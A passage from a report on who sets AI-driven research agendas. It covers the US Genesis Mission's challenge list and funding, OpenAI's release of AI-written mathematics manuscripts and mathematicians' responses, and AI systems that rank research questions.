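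Neither the list nor the press release includes the drafters' names, an account of any consultation or any rejected candidates. The best clues suggest that the list came from the Department of Energy's own offices and laboratories. Eight of the 26 challenges belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. They include new ways to purify plutonium and faster production of weapons. *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, a set of department slides, lists ten projects that were under way by late March and presents them as work on the challenges. One was called "From Quarks to Cosmos", and the matching challenge is "Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos". The overlap suggests that officials built at least part of the list around work their laboratories were already doing or wanted to do.

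### What the companies do

The department signed initial agreements with 24 companies in December 2025, two months before it published the list, so the companies had an opportunity to influence it. The public record shows companies supplying the machinery. The chipmaker AMD is a partner on one of the department's new supercomputers, and Nvidia and Oracle's cloud business are partners on two more. By late November 2026, industry had committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and similar support, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

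Companies also join the Genesis Mission Consortium, along with universities and philanthropies. It grew from about 40 members in July to around 70 in November. Members find partners, hear about funding calls and join working groups on models, data, computing and robotics. The Department of Energy's list of the consortium's functions doesn't include choosing the challenges.

A supplier can still affect the agenda without a formal role in setting it. Gil told staff at Brookhaven that there was a "massive" gap between the computing power researchers could use and what the laboratories have. If companies fill that gap, a project that runs well on their chips and models will probably move faster than one that doesn't. Several challenges also suit the partners' businesses. One aims to speed up new data-centre technology, another to produce more efficient chips for AI, and the page on nuclear power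 mentions AI data centres as a reason the country needs more electricity. This gives the companies a motive to ask for those challenges, but it isn't evidence that they did.

### An open call on a closed list

In March the department invited applications for $293 million in funding. Small teams could ask for $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and larger ones for $6 million to $15 million over three years. A small team has to show, with numbers, that AI gives its research a real advantage before it can compete for the larger awards.

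The call covered 17 of the 26 challenges, plus four general topics such as AI for scientific reasoning. The nuclear security administration handles its eight challenges separately, and the call omitted the remaining one, on buildings. Applicants therefore had much freedom in how to approach a challenge and some in which question to ask within it, but no say in what the challenges were.

Many scientists wanted to take part. Gil told Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that the call was a departmental record, about two and a half times the size of the next largest. In July Wright announced 278 winning projects, selected from a response spanning all 50 states, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The response shows that many researchers found something on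 the list worth doing, or at least wanted the funding, but not whether they would have chosen the same priorities.

The list grew on 22 July, when Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments from over 15 agencies. FedScoop reported that it went from 26 challenges to 33, and that some of the additions were new while others were split from existing challenges. This step took about five months, though Trump's order had given Kratsios about one.

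The $5 billion may not all be new money. UIDP's *U.S. OSTP and Genesis Mission Updates* (2026), a briefing from a network of universities and companies, describes the commitments as a mix of research awards, future funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. A dataset that an agency already owns may be very useful, but it doesn't add funding.

The expansion changed the agenda as well as the funding. February's list contained no challenge devoted to disease. The new challenges include childhood cancer, the causes of chronic disease, veterans' health and drug discovery, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). As part of the drug discovery challenge, health officials, the Energy Department and the Pentagon will look for new uses for existing drugs. Researchers who want to test an old drug for silicosis might now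 have somewhere to apply, because a different department was able to add to the list.

### How a challenge becomes a number

"Delivering Nuclear Energy That is Faster, Safer, Cheaper" shows how a broad wish becomes a target outcome with a measure. In February the department aimed for schedules at least twice as fast and operating costs more than 50% lower. It gave no baseline for either figure and no number for "safer".

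By November the Department of Energy had set different targets for Prometheus, the project Idaho National Laboratory leads on this challenge. Prometheus is supposed to make design and licensing ten times faster and manufacturing three times faster. The earlier goals of twice-as-fast deployment and 50% lower operating costs remain, but now as something the project will help industry achieve.

To see why the change matters, suppose a reactor takes ten years to complete: three for design and licensing, two for manufacturing and five for construction.

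- Design and licensing, ten times faster: 3 years becomes 0.3
- Manufacturing, three times faster: 2 years becomes about 0.7
- Construction, unchanged: 5 years

The total is now about six years. Prometheus has met both of its targets, but the reactor arrives only 1.7 times sooner, short of the original goal. Project managers can reasonably prefer a measure they control, but the original measure is more useful to anyone who wants the electricity.

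The department states its target for the electricity grid inconsistently. The full list of challenges calls for decisions 20 to 100 times faster and an improvement of "at least" 10% in the cost and reliability of electricity, but the press release from the same day says "up to" 10%. An AI system that improved both by 3% would miss the first target but fit the second. Cost and reliability can also conflict, since spare capacity makes a grid more reliable but more expensive, and the department doesn't explain how to trade one for the other. A grid operator who has to program an objective function will need to decide, probably with little involvement from the officials who wrote the challenge.

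Other challenges get their first numerical targets from the projects under them. The quantum systems challenge had none in February. Brookhaven and the company Infleqtion now have a project under it to keep a quantum sensor stable automatically. They aim to cut calibration from hours to minutes and at least double the signal-to-noise ratio. The people closest to the instrument appear to have had more influence over these targets than anyone in Washington.

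The mission is supposed to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Gil has also set dates for parts of it, including reliable quantum computers by 2028 and commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The doubling will be harder to check than these dates because it depends on how officials measure productivity. If they use papers per dollar, an AI that writes papers could quickly double the figure without improving the research.

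### Jeannot's charge of capture

In *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), Emmanuel Jeannot of Inria, France's national institute for computer science, accepts that AI can do valuable science and thinks it deserves serious investment. But he objects to how few people decide what it works on.

He starts with an argument close to Polanyi's, that science gains when thousands of researchers follow their curiosity without a committee's approval. Nobody had planned the discovery of penicillin, or of the link between a stomach bacterium and ulcers. The Genesis Mission, by contrast, comes from political and industrial decisions by a few actors, so he thinks its agenda belongs to the institutions that built it and not to science.

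Jeannot's main evidence is climate research, which he says is missing from the mission's priorities "not by accident", because the administration has downgraded it and moved the Energy Department away from it. He also thinks the omission will last. Once most large-scale research runs on this kind of infrastructure, questions outside its agenda will be slower to answer, harder to notice and harder to fund. A new government can change the priorities but will inherit the machines. The companies also have an interest in science that is easy to compute and sell.

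Jeannot overstates some of this. He puts the scale at tens of billions of dollars, but the federal and industry commitments announced by November 2026 come to about $7.5 billion, part of which is data and access. He also describes the mission's physics as relevant to defence, but the February list includes a challenge on dark matter and the imbalance between matter and antimatter, a subject far removed from weapons.

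He is mostly right about climate. None of the 26 challenges is about climate change, and the word "climate" doesn't appear in the list. One challenge, "Predicting U.S. Water for Energy", comes close. It covers clouds, rivers, groundwater and the water cycle, and it draws on the Energy Exascale Earth System Model, which the department built to simulate the planet's climate. But its purpose is to predict how much water will be available for producing energy, over weeks to years. Someone trying to predict how warm the 2070s will be would get better tools from it but no money to use them for that purpose.

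The July expansion still doesn't seem to make climate change a goal. Officials publicised additions on health, roads and bridges, space, software security and weapons components, but none on climate. The closest is a challenge on natural resources, in which the Interior Department will combine its data on water, minerals, underground energy and living things, so the list includes some climate science under other names.

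To show that omitting climate amounts to capture under the test that Carpenter and Moss proposed, Jeannot would first need an account of whom the agenda should serve. His account is roughly that publicly funded science should take on humanity's most urgent questions, but Trump's order sets different purposes: scientific discovery, national security, "energy dominance", productivity and a technological lead over other countries. Leaving out climate doesn't divert the agenda from those purposes, though it looks much worse when judged by the interests of everyone whom climate change will affect. Kitcher's later work would support that broader standard.

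Jeannot would also have to show a shift. Because the mission is new, he has to compare it with the department's earlier research, but he gives no spending figures for climate science before and after 2025. The shift may well be real, and if so, a few lines from the department's budgets would show it.

Jeannot can show that the administration meant to downgrade climate research, because it did so openly. But an elected government that follows its own stated policy is a poor fit for the "special interest" in the test, unless somebody shows that it was acting for a narrower group. That group could be oil and gas producers, since a challenge on underground energy aims to recover more hydrocarbons, or it could be AI companies. Jeannot presents no evidence that either asked for anything, and he says the process he describes doesn't require a conspiracy. He may be right about how agendas narrow,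 but that means he is describing something other than capture in the strict sense.

The remaining complaint is still serious. A few officials left a major subject off the list, gave no reasons and may have made it harder to study for years. His argument about lasting effects most needs testing, and the evidence so far is mixed. Officials added several health challenges within five months, so the list can change quickly when they want it to. A later government could also use the water models to study climate, but it would have a harder time recovering the years of data that nobody collected or the students who went into another field.

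### The government's case

Officials can answer Jeannot with a version of Truman's argument. An elected president signed the order and his appointees wrote the list, so voters know whom to blame if it is bad. This is a sound argument for Trump's right to decide. But he announced the mission a year after his election, so nobody voted for these 26 challenges, and his mandate is little evidence that the public would agree with the decisions.

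They can also point to national need. Gil argues that the United States must not fall behind China in using AI for science. Nuclear cleanup may be a stronger example. The department expects to spend some $540 billion over decades on cleaning up its nuclear sites, including about 90 million gallons of highly radioactive waste, and it put this problem on the list. Scientists choosing their own problems, as in Polanyi's republic of science, might have neglected the waste for a long time, since few people enter physics to work on it.

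In his July testimony to the House Science Committee (2026), Kratsios also argued that the challenges are meant to address some of the hardest problems in priority areas and to bring government, universities and industry together on them. The open call partly supports him. Officials chose the subjects, but researchers across the country proposed the projects, and the department selected 278 of them instead of giving the money to a few favourites.

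Finally, Congress has to fund the mission. Gil has said that it can't succeed at the scale he wants "without Congress making it their own", and lawmakers of both parties have supported it. The need for congressional funding is the government's best argument that the mission is legitimate, because Congress includes the president's opponents. It also makes the budget a fair test of how far Congress agrees.

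### The fight over money

A narrow list does limited harm if other funders pay for what it leaves out. In the same budget season, however, the White House proposed cutting one of the largest of those funders, the National Science Foundation, by 55%, to $4.0 billion for fiscal 2027. The foundation had received about $8.8 billion in each of the previous two fiscal years. Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, quotes Asad Ramzanali, a science official under President Biden, who welcomed the Genesis awards but worried about the cuts around them. He noted that the foundation had paid for decades of the research behind today's AI. A foundation spokesperson replied that its work and the Energy Department's complement each other.

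The White House also asked for $7.1 billion for the Energy Department's Office of Science, 13% less than in 2026, and $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing, FedScoop's *Energy needs 'a lot more' funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* reported. Those figures imply that the Office of Science would have lost about $1.1 billion, close to what the new office would have received.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Request for 2027 | Congress by late November 2026 |
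|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | about $8.8 billion | $4.0 billion | Senate appropriators proposed a modest increase, unlike the House |
| Energy Department, Office of Science | about $8.2 billion (implied) | $7.1 billion | no final decision |
| Energy Department, AI and quantum office | no comparable budget | $1.2 billion | both chambers rejected the request |

Senate appropriators offered at most about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. That is plainly less than the White House wanted, though it isn't directly comparable with the $1.2 billion, which was for one office. Congress had not passed a final budget by late November, and a stopgap law kept the department's funding at 2026 levels until 11 December.

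Meanwhile, reports appeared that Gil's office was diverting research funds to the mission. Gil rejected this in a November interview with the American Institute of Physics, and Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that he "pushed back" on the reports. The bluntest version of the accusation comes from a weak source, a blog post by the vendor Granted AI. *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research* claims that the mission has no new appropriation of its own and draws on the existing Office of Science budget.

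Part of that claim is undisputed. Gil told FedScoop early in 2026 that the department was using money Congress had already appropriated for the year to "launch a lot of these efforts". The disagreement is about what the money would otherwise have paid for. Little has changed if a laboratory was going to study fusion anyway and now does so with AI under a Genesis label, but if a chemist lost a grant so that the department could fund an AI agent, money has moved from that chemist's research to AI.

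Even if the entire $293 million had come out of the Office of Science in a single year, it would have taken only about 3.6% of that office's budget. The real share is lower, because five other offices took part in the call. But *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the department had also announced $320 million in December 2025 for the platform and related AI projects. A small share of a whole budget can also be a large share of one field's grants. Comparing grants by field before and after the mission began would show whether they shifted, which Jeannot's case lacks evidence for, and would be more reliable than either side's statements.

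### Who can object

The people who wrote the list also review it. The order requires Wright to report to the president every year, through Kratsios and the White House budget director, with the first report due by 24 November 2026. Each report must cover the platform's condition, its users, research results, partnerships with companies and any further powers the mission needs. The order doesn't require Wright to send the report to Congress, publish it or explain why one challenge made the list and another didn't.

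The department presented its slides on the mission to the Office of Science's advisory committee of outside experts on 27 March 2026, six weeks after it had published the list. Even if the department had presented them earlier, the committee could only have recommended changes, because committees of this kind have no power to order them.

A scientist or patient with a complaint has even less recourse, because the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Presidents routinely include such a clause, and it doesn't prevent lawsuits under other laws, but it leaves the silicosis clinic without the kind of appeal that Daniels and Sabin wanted. The clinic could write to Wright, lobby the health department to propose a new challenge, or wait for the next election.

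Congress is the only body outside the administration with real power over the mission. The House Science Committee questioned Gil in December 2025, before the list came out, and Kratsios on 22 July 2026, hours after he announced the expansion. Hearings let lawmakers embarrass an official, but so far Congress has changed the outcome only through its control over spending, when both chambers turned down the $1.2 billion. Cutting the budget is an imprecise way to correct the list, because it would slow the work on childhood cancer along with the work on plutonium and would do nothing for climate science.

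Gil wants a bipartisan law that would make the mission permanent, so that it doesn't depend on an executive order that the next president could revoke. In return, Congress could require the department to publish the candidates it rejects, take proposals from outside government and give reasons to the people it turns down.

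## OpenAI's mathematics release: a company picks the problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model that the public could not use. Most mathematicians learned which problems the company had picked only when they saw the answers, so they had no chance to challenge the selection beforehand. The officials behind the Genesis Mission, by contrast, published their list of problems, and Congress could refuse to fund the work.

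### From 4,000 problems to 722 manuscripts

OpenAI says the work began when it expanded its mathematical evaluations because its models had outgrown the existing ones, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Staff gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results they judged significant enough, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports. They grouped the manuscripts into 372 families, or roughly one for every eleven problems. Each family may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

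OpenAI therefore selected the problems and then the results. Press accounts give the number of problems but no rule for choosing them. The rule matters because a company that worked through published lists of open problems would cover mathematics quite differently from one that favoured fields where answers are easy to check.

OpenAI's motive is clearer for the most famous problems, the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it applied its model to them, and spent millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing that its rival Anthropic had solved at least one. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

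Most of the October results needed far less, on average about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. Nearly all came from one AI agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. A company needs little reason to try a problem when the attempt takes so little computing.

OpenAI released the manuscripts under an open-source licence, with estimates of the computing used and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. It has not released the prompts, the model's name or the model, though it says it is working to release the model.

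On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results but withheld one of the proofs. It said the model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as sound mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a "shepherding committee" of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. They released it about a month later, after criticism. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a hostile post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, relays their defence that they had a responsibility to check an important claim they had not solicited. The blogger objects, rightly it seems, that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so nobody outside could challenge it for a month.

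### What checking has found

About 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. If each family has one main result, about 156 of those results have a formal proof and 216 don't.

A successful Lean check doesn't show that a result is new or important. It also doesn't show that the manuscript is right, because the Lean code and the manuscript may contain different arguments. Hindustan Times reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found this problem in the September Navier–Stokes work. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, but people who read the paper may still be reading an argument that no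 computer has checked.

The day after the October release, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. These early corrections are a poor guide to how many errors remain, because nobody could have read 722 manuscripts in a day. OpenAI had warned that results without a formal proof might have problems.

### Who appointed the advisory group

OpenAI consulted mathematicians before the release. Twenty-five leading mathematicians had signed an open letter in September, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. According to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, they argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. That goal is close to the aim of science that Heidari and Mohseni defend.

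After the letter, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. The mathematicians and the company agreed to create an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and the mathematicians invited others to join. OpenAI thus chose whom to approach first, those mathematicians helped choose the rest, and mathematicians at large had no vote.

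The nine members are unpaid, and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides their technical and legal support. One member, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, defends the group's independence in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026). He writes that the members signed nothing restricting their public statements beyond "the obvious confidentiality requirements". However, the group cannot overrule OpenAI.

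AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published a week before OpenAI's release, asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. Most of the document covers what companies should do if they continue this testing.

| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
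| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Said it would keep testing its most advanced models on mathematics |
| Put results in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, which keeps earlier versions |
| Publish the model's name, prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost | Published computing estimates and ten summaries, but no name or prompts |
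| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Formalised about 42% of the main results |
| Explain how it chose the problems, and how many similar ones the model failed to solve | Published figures on problems attempted; press accounts mention no rule of choice |
| Let existing nonprofits decide which work on understanding to fund | Pledged $5 million to a fund at the Simons Foundation, a large private supporter of mathematics |

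The group influenced how OpenAI published its results. It had no visible effect on the decision to keep setting problems for a private model.

### "Denied agency" and "biased selection"

On 25 October AGMAI responded to another practice, in which companies choose the mathematicians who will interpret AI results. Zeki Seskir, who works on technology assessment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, reports two of AGMAI's complaints in *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* (2026).

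The first complaint, "denied agency", is that the wider community loses some of its freedom to decide how to take up the results when a company names the interpreters. Another, "biased selection", is that the company's choice of interpreters may draw researchers towards its own priorities.

Suppose two equally able specialists read a new proof, and one thinks it opens up a field while the other thinks it is a dead end. If the company asks the first to write the survey article, students will read that the proof opens up a field, even though the author is sincere and the company has not told anyone what to write.

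Companies already make such choices. According to Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao told The Observer that Anthropic pays mathematicians to formalise and write up its models' solutions, and so decides who writes the paper.

In its September recommendations, AGMAI proposes that companies pay for the work of understanding without directing it. Mathematicians would organise the work themselves, and established nonprofits would choose which efforts to support.

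OpenAI's next announcement, on 26 October, partly addressed this. The company invited academic working groups to explain its results, promised them independence over their conclusions, and let them help decide how to release the material. Seskir adds that a separate contribution to the Simons Foundation supports independently managed work on AI-generated results. OpenAI also acknowledged that its choice of the first conveners affects who takes part first and who gets early access.

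This candid admission leaves most of AGMAI's complaint unanswered. An independent working group can write what it wants, but OpenAI still chose who would start the group and what it would study. For example, one of the October results concerns the Kakeya conjecture, a geometry problem about rotating a needle in the smallest possible space. Mathematicians are completely free in how they explain that proof, but they are still spending the year on a topic OpenAI chose.

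### What the Leiden Declaration warned about

Mathematicians had anticipated some of this. After a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, a working group of 16 researchers spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026. The declaration warns that as technology companies become more involved, mathematicians may favour questions that suit AI methods, and the subject could lose its autonomy. According to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*, the working group thinks pressure on university budgets makes this worse by giving researchers more reason to work with companies. An article from UC San Diego contrasts a question's suitability for automation with its "deeper intrinsic value".

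The drafters broadly believe that mathematicians should direct mathematics, a view Polanyi would have shared. They fear that researchers will serve AI developers instead of pursuing the free, self-directed inquiry of universities, according to Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026).

More than 150 professors backed the declaration at its launch, and hundreds of people have signed it since. The International Mathematical Union, the field's main international body, also endorsed it. The Union's vice-president, Ulrike Tillmann, who later joined AGMAI, wrote that human judgement and the shared values of mathematicians must guide research. These endorsements suggest that many mathematicians share the worry. But mathematicians have a stake in whether they should be in charge, and Kitcher would also want to hear from the people who pay for mathematics and use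 it.

### How a company could steer a field without funding it

Funders steer research by choosing which questions to fund. A company with a strong enough model might steer it by publishing answers, because other people then have to work out what the answers mean.

Checking and rewriting the proofs could take a lot of work. Seskir describes how the knot theorist Robert Lipshitz used a $20-a-month Claude subscription to pursue questions he had set aside. He spent 50 to 100 hours checking and rewriting the proofs for one paper. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would take 36,100 to 72,200 hours, or about 23 to 45 years of full-time work at 1,600 hours a year. The total could be lower, since manuscripts in a family overlap and Lean does some of the checking. It could also be much higher, because Lipshitz had guided the research himself and knew what his models' work was meant to achieve.

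Forty-five years of work would be a small burden if all the world's mathematicians shared it, but only a handful of specialists may be able to judge a given proof. If they spend six months on it, they have to postpone work on their own questions. Scientific American reported that journal editors were already receiving more AI proofs than they could vet.

Jobs and prestige would follow. If the first good explanation of a machine's proof earns its author invitations and a job, graduate students will choose topics related to other released proofs. A few years later, those students will teach these topics and sit on hiring committees, and the company's test problems will have become part of the field's research agenda.

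This part is still a prediction, and there is reason to doubt it. In CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, a mathematician with 45 years in the field writes that his colleagues now attach more prestige to proofs than to understanding. If that continues, explaining a machine's proof will be poorly rewarded work, and ambitious young people may avoid it. Mathematicians would have to change what they reward before the company gained much influence over careers.

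AGMAI's own remedy could help cause that change. Funding for understanding AI results draws researchers towards the problems that companies chose, even if a foundation distributes the money impartially. A grant that researchers could also spend on unrelated questions wouldn't have this effect, though it would leave more AI proofs unexplained.

Carpenter and Moss's test also requires evidence of a lasting shift and of intent. Two months is too short to establish a lasting shift, but one could look for it by comparing thesis topics and job advertisements over several years in fields with many released results and fields with few. Michael Harris of Columbia University, a co-author of the declaration, told AFP that the companies use mathematics to attract investment. Competition for investors would explain why they choose famous problems, but it doesn't show that anyone intended to redirect mathematics.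 So far, OpenAI has demonstrated a means of capture, but nobody has shown that capture has happened.

### Public answers to old questions

Anyone can read the manuscripts, check them and build on them, which is more than most companies allow with their research. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the aim should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge, whether people or AI make the discoveries. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but sees no merit in keeping problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. AGMAI partly agrees, since it asks companies that already have significant results to release them as soon as they responsibly can.

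Juhász's argument is a good defence of publishing, but it doesn't address access to the model. A mathematician who reads one of the proofs may want to know whether the method works in a neighbouring case. OpenAI's staff can ask the model immediately, while everyone else has to use a weaker model or wait.

Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, asked why companies should decide who uses the most powerful tools at a meeting of leading mathematicians at the Royal Society in London on 29 October. He accepts that companies may keep some secrets, such as a way to break the encryption that protects online commerce. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, a research board decides who gets access, with advice from scientific committees.

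OpenAI has replied that it is widening access. Its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* offers 100,000 researchers at selected institutions free use of the company's frontier models, and says OpenAI wants to keep researchers "in control". OpenAI and Anthropic have also each promised the Simons Foundation $5 million to give some researchers access. Infobae reports that Ana Caraiani, a Romanian mathematician at Imperial College London, said at the time of the meeting that no institution in Romania could apply to use the models, and that most countries were in the same position. Wider access would let more people ask their own questions, but the companies would still set the terms of access.

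Mathematicians can also ignore the release. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, has asked them to go further and stop working with OpenAI. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the association has 752 members, which shows that refusal is possible. Refusing is much easier for a professor with a permanent post than for a student who has spent three years on a problem that appears among the 372 families. The student can't publish the same result as new, and has to read the machine's proof to find out what is left to do. Ignoring a false proof is also risky, because other people may rely on it.

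AHM's (2026) statement on the release is weakest where it says that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Mathematicians posed many of the problems themselves, some of them decades ago, and anyone who publishes an open problem invites others to solve it. The Clay Institute even offered prizes for solving its seven problems.

However, the people who pose problems don't necessarily decide which ones come first. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 open problems, 100 from each of ten fields. It solves 90, of which 70 are in combinatorics because the problems there have short statements and suit its methods. Combinatorialists now have 70 proofs to digest, and their field looks the most active. Mathematicians wrote every problem on the list, but none of them decided that combinatorics should come first. The Leiden drafters worried about this kind of drift, which can happen without bad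 intent.

### Owning the institution and renting the model

Seskir proposes a way for researchers to use powerful models without letting the supplier run their field. His Collaborative Debating Models would, despite the name, be research communities with shared software. Each would keep a continuously revised account of one topic. He describes it as a topical journal crossed with a reference library, a preprint server and Wikipedia.

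Suppose two studies of a treatment disagree. An AI agent reconstructs the assumptions behind each, and a specialist notices that the studies covered different kinds of patients. Editors then revise the shared account, record why, and give contributors a way to challenge the change. Each original study keeps its authors' names and findings.

A publisher, a scholarly association or university, a public funding agency or an AI company could own such a community. Seskir likes ownership by an AI company least, because a company that controlled both the best models and the place where researchers work could require them to accept its commercial priorities in order to take part.

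He proposes separating ownership of the institution from the purchase of AI services. A mathematical society could own the community, appoint its editors and rent a model, under a contract that lets it export all its work and continue with another supplier. As a modest precedent, he cites his own institute in Karlsruhe, which owns the journal *TATuP* and has an outside publisher, oekom, produce it.

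This would address much of AGMAI's October complaint. The society would pick the people who interpret a new proof, so the company couldn't favour its friends. If the editors thought the proof a dead end, they could say so in the account that every newcomer reads. Seskir concedes that well-known researchers might dominate, in which case a different narrow group would be selecting.

The right to switch suppliers offers limited protection when the alternatives are much weaker. If the society's supplier doubles its price and the only alternative solves half as many problems, the society can take its files and leave, but its members will fall behind colleagues who stay with the supplier. Hairer has said that open-source models are no substitute because they can't compete with the most advanced ones, and that two American companies could end up controlling an essential research tool.

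The separation also doesn't extend to the choice of problems. OpenAI ran 4,000 problems through its own model and published the results it liked, and it didn't need to own a journal or sell anything to a mathematical society to do so. It could do the same again even if every field had an institution of the kind Seskir describes, though those institutions would be better placed to decide how much attention the results deserved. Mathematicians would need some control over the model's time to share in choosing the problems, as physicists have at the collider, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has offered them that.

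## AI systems that rank research questions

At OpenAI, staff chose which problems to give their mathematics model. Other teams have built software that proposes research questions itself and ranks them. Whoever sets the ranking criteria influences what people study, because a scientist or funder sees the top-ranked questions first.

### Three systems and what they look for

SciMuse ranks ideas by how interesting a senior scientist would find them. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) built a map of 123,128 scientific concepts from more than 58 million papers, linking two concepts whenever they appeared in the same title or abstract. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the titles of two researchers' recent papers, usually with a pair of concepts from the map, and asked it to propose a joint project.

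Gu and Krenn invited 267 randomly chosen group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation, to rate the ideas from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). The 110 who took part, all but six from natural science institutes, gave 4,451 ratings. The average was 2.40 and the most common rating was 1, but about a quarter of the ideas got a 4 or 5. In a small comparison, PhD students who had ten minutes to write each idea did about as well.

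Gu and Krenn used 2,996 of these ratings to train and test a small neural network that predicts which ideas will get a 4 or 5. Across the tests, about 49% of the network's five highest-ranked ideas got one of those ratings, compared with roughly 24% of all the ideas in the set.

Gu and Krenn chose to judge ideas by how much they interested the group leaders. By "interest" they mean enough curiosity to give an idea more thought, which they distinguish from importance. If the group leaders find silicosis uninteresting, it will rank low, however many stone-cutters have it. The group leaders also preferred projects with researchers whose work was close to their own, possibly because they liked what they already knew. A neglected subject may be left out entirely, because a two-word concept had to appear in at least nine papers to be included.

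Google's AI co-scientist starts from a goal that a scientist writes in ordinary language. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of AI agents, all running on Google's Gemini model, that propose hypotheses, check them against the literature and enter them in a tournament. A ranking agent compares the hypotheses, and each win or loss changes their Elo ratings, the scores used to rank chess players. Other agents then revise and combine the hypotheses for further rounds.

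Google's team set the default ranking criteria for its AI co-scientist, which include plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. A scientist who wants others, such as low cost, has to add them. Across 203 research goals, ratings rose the longer the system worked, but the system produced those ratings itself. In a small outside check, specialists ranked four AI systems' answers to 11 problems. The co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, which is only slightly better than the 2.5 that four equally good systems would each average.

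The ranking matters even when people make the final choice. In a search for existing drugs that might treat an aggressive leukaemia, oncologists saw only the 30 top-ranked candidates and picked five to test, three of which inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. If a better drug was ranked 31st, the oncologists could not pick it.

The third system is Fujimura's agent, which wrote 77 candidate questions across nine fields and chose among them by its own scores. Each question must start from a technology that became possible around 2024 or later. If anyone could study the question without that technology, the agent has to revise or discard it before scoring. Fujimura wrote this rule to stop the agent from adding new technology to questions that don't need it. Like the agent's limit on obvious ideas, the rule would probably eliminate the silicosis question, because doctors could test an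 old drug with an ordinary clinical trial. A different AI model criticises the top five candidates, but the agent decides which criticisms to accept.

| System | What puts a question near the top | Who chose the measure | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciMuse | Predicted interest to a group leader | Gu and Krenn | A network trained on group leaders' ratings |
| AI co-scientist | Wins against rival hypotheses, within criteria such as novelty and plausibility | Google's team, with additions by the user | Google's own model |
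| Fujimura's agent | Impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability | Fujimura | The agent, after one critique from another model |

### Five ways to steer

In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, Donal Khosrowi, a philosopher at Leibniz University Hannover, groups SciMuse and the co-scientist with programs that forecast which topics scientists will work on next. He objects that developers present these systems as predictors. Scientists use them to decide what to work on, so a system that works as intended must change the course of research. He asks whether the change is an improvement. That depends on pursuitworthiness, which is how much a question deserves investigation, and a question can deserve investigation even if nobody is likely to study it.

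Khosrowi compares the discoveries people would pursue without the software to those they would pursue with it, and finds five possible effects:

1. Acceleration: scientists reach a discovery sooner that they would have made anyway.
2. Expansion: they take up a worthwhile question that they would otherwise have missed, such as whether an old heart drug slows lung scarring.
3. Misdirection: they take up a poor question that they would otherwise have left alone.
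4. Foreclosure: they abandon a worthwhile question. A silicosis specialist might switch to a recommended asthma project, for example.
5. Prevention: they drop a poor question that would have wasted their time.

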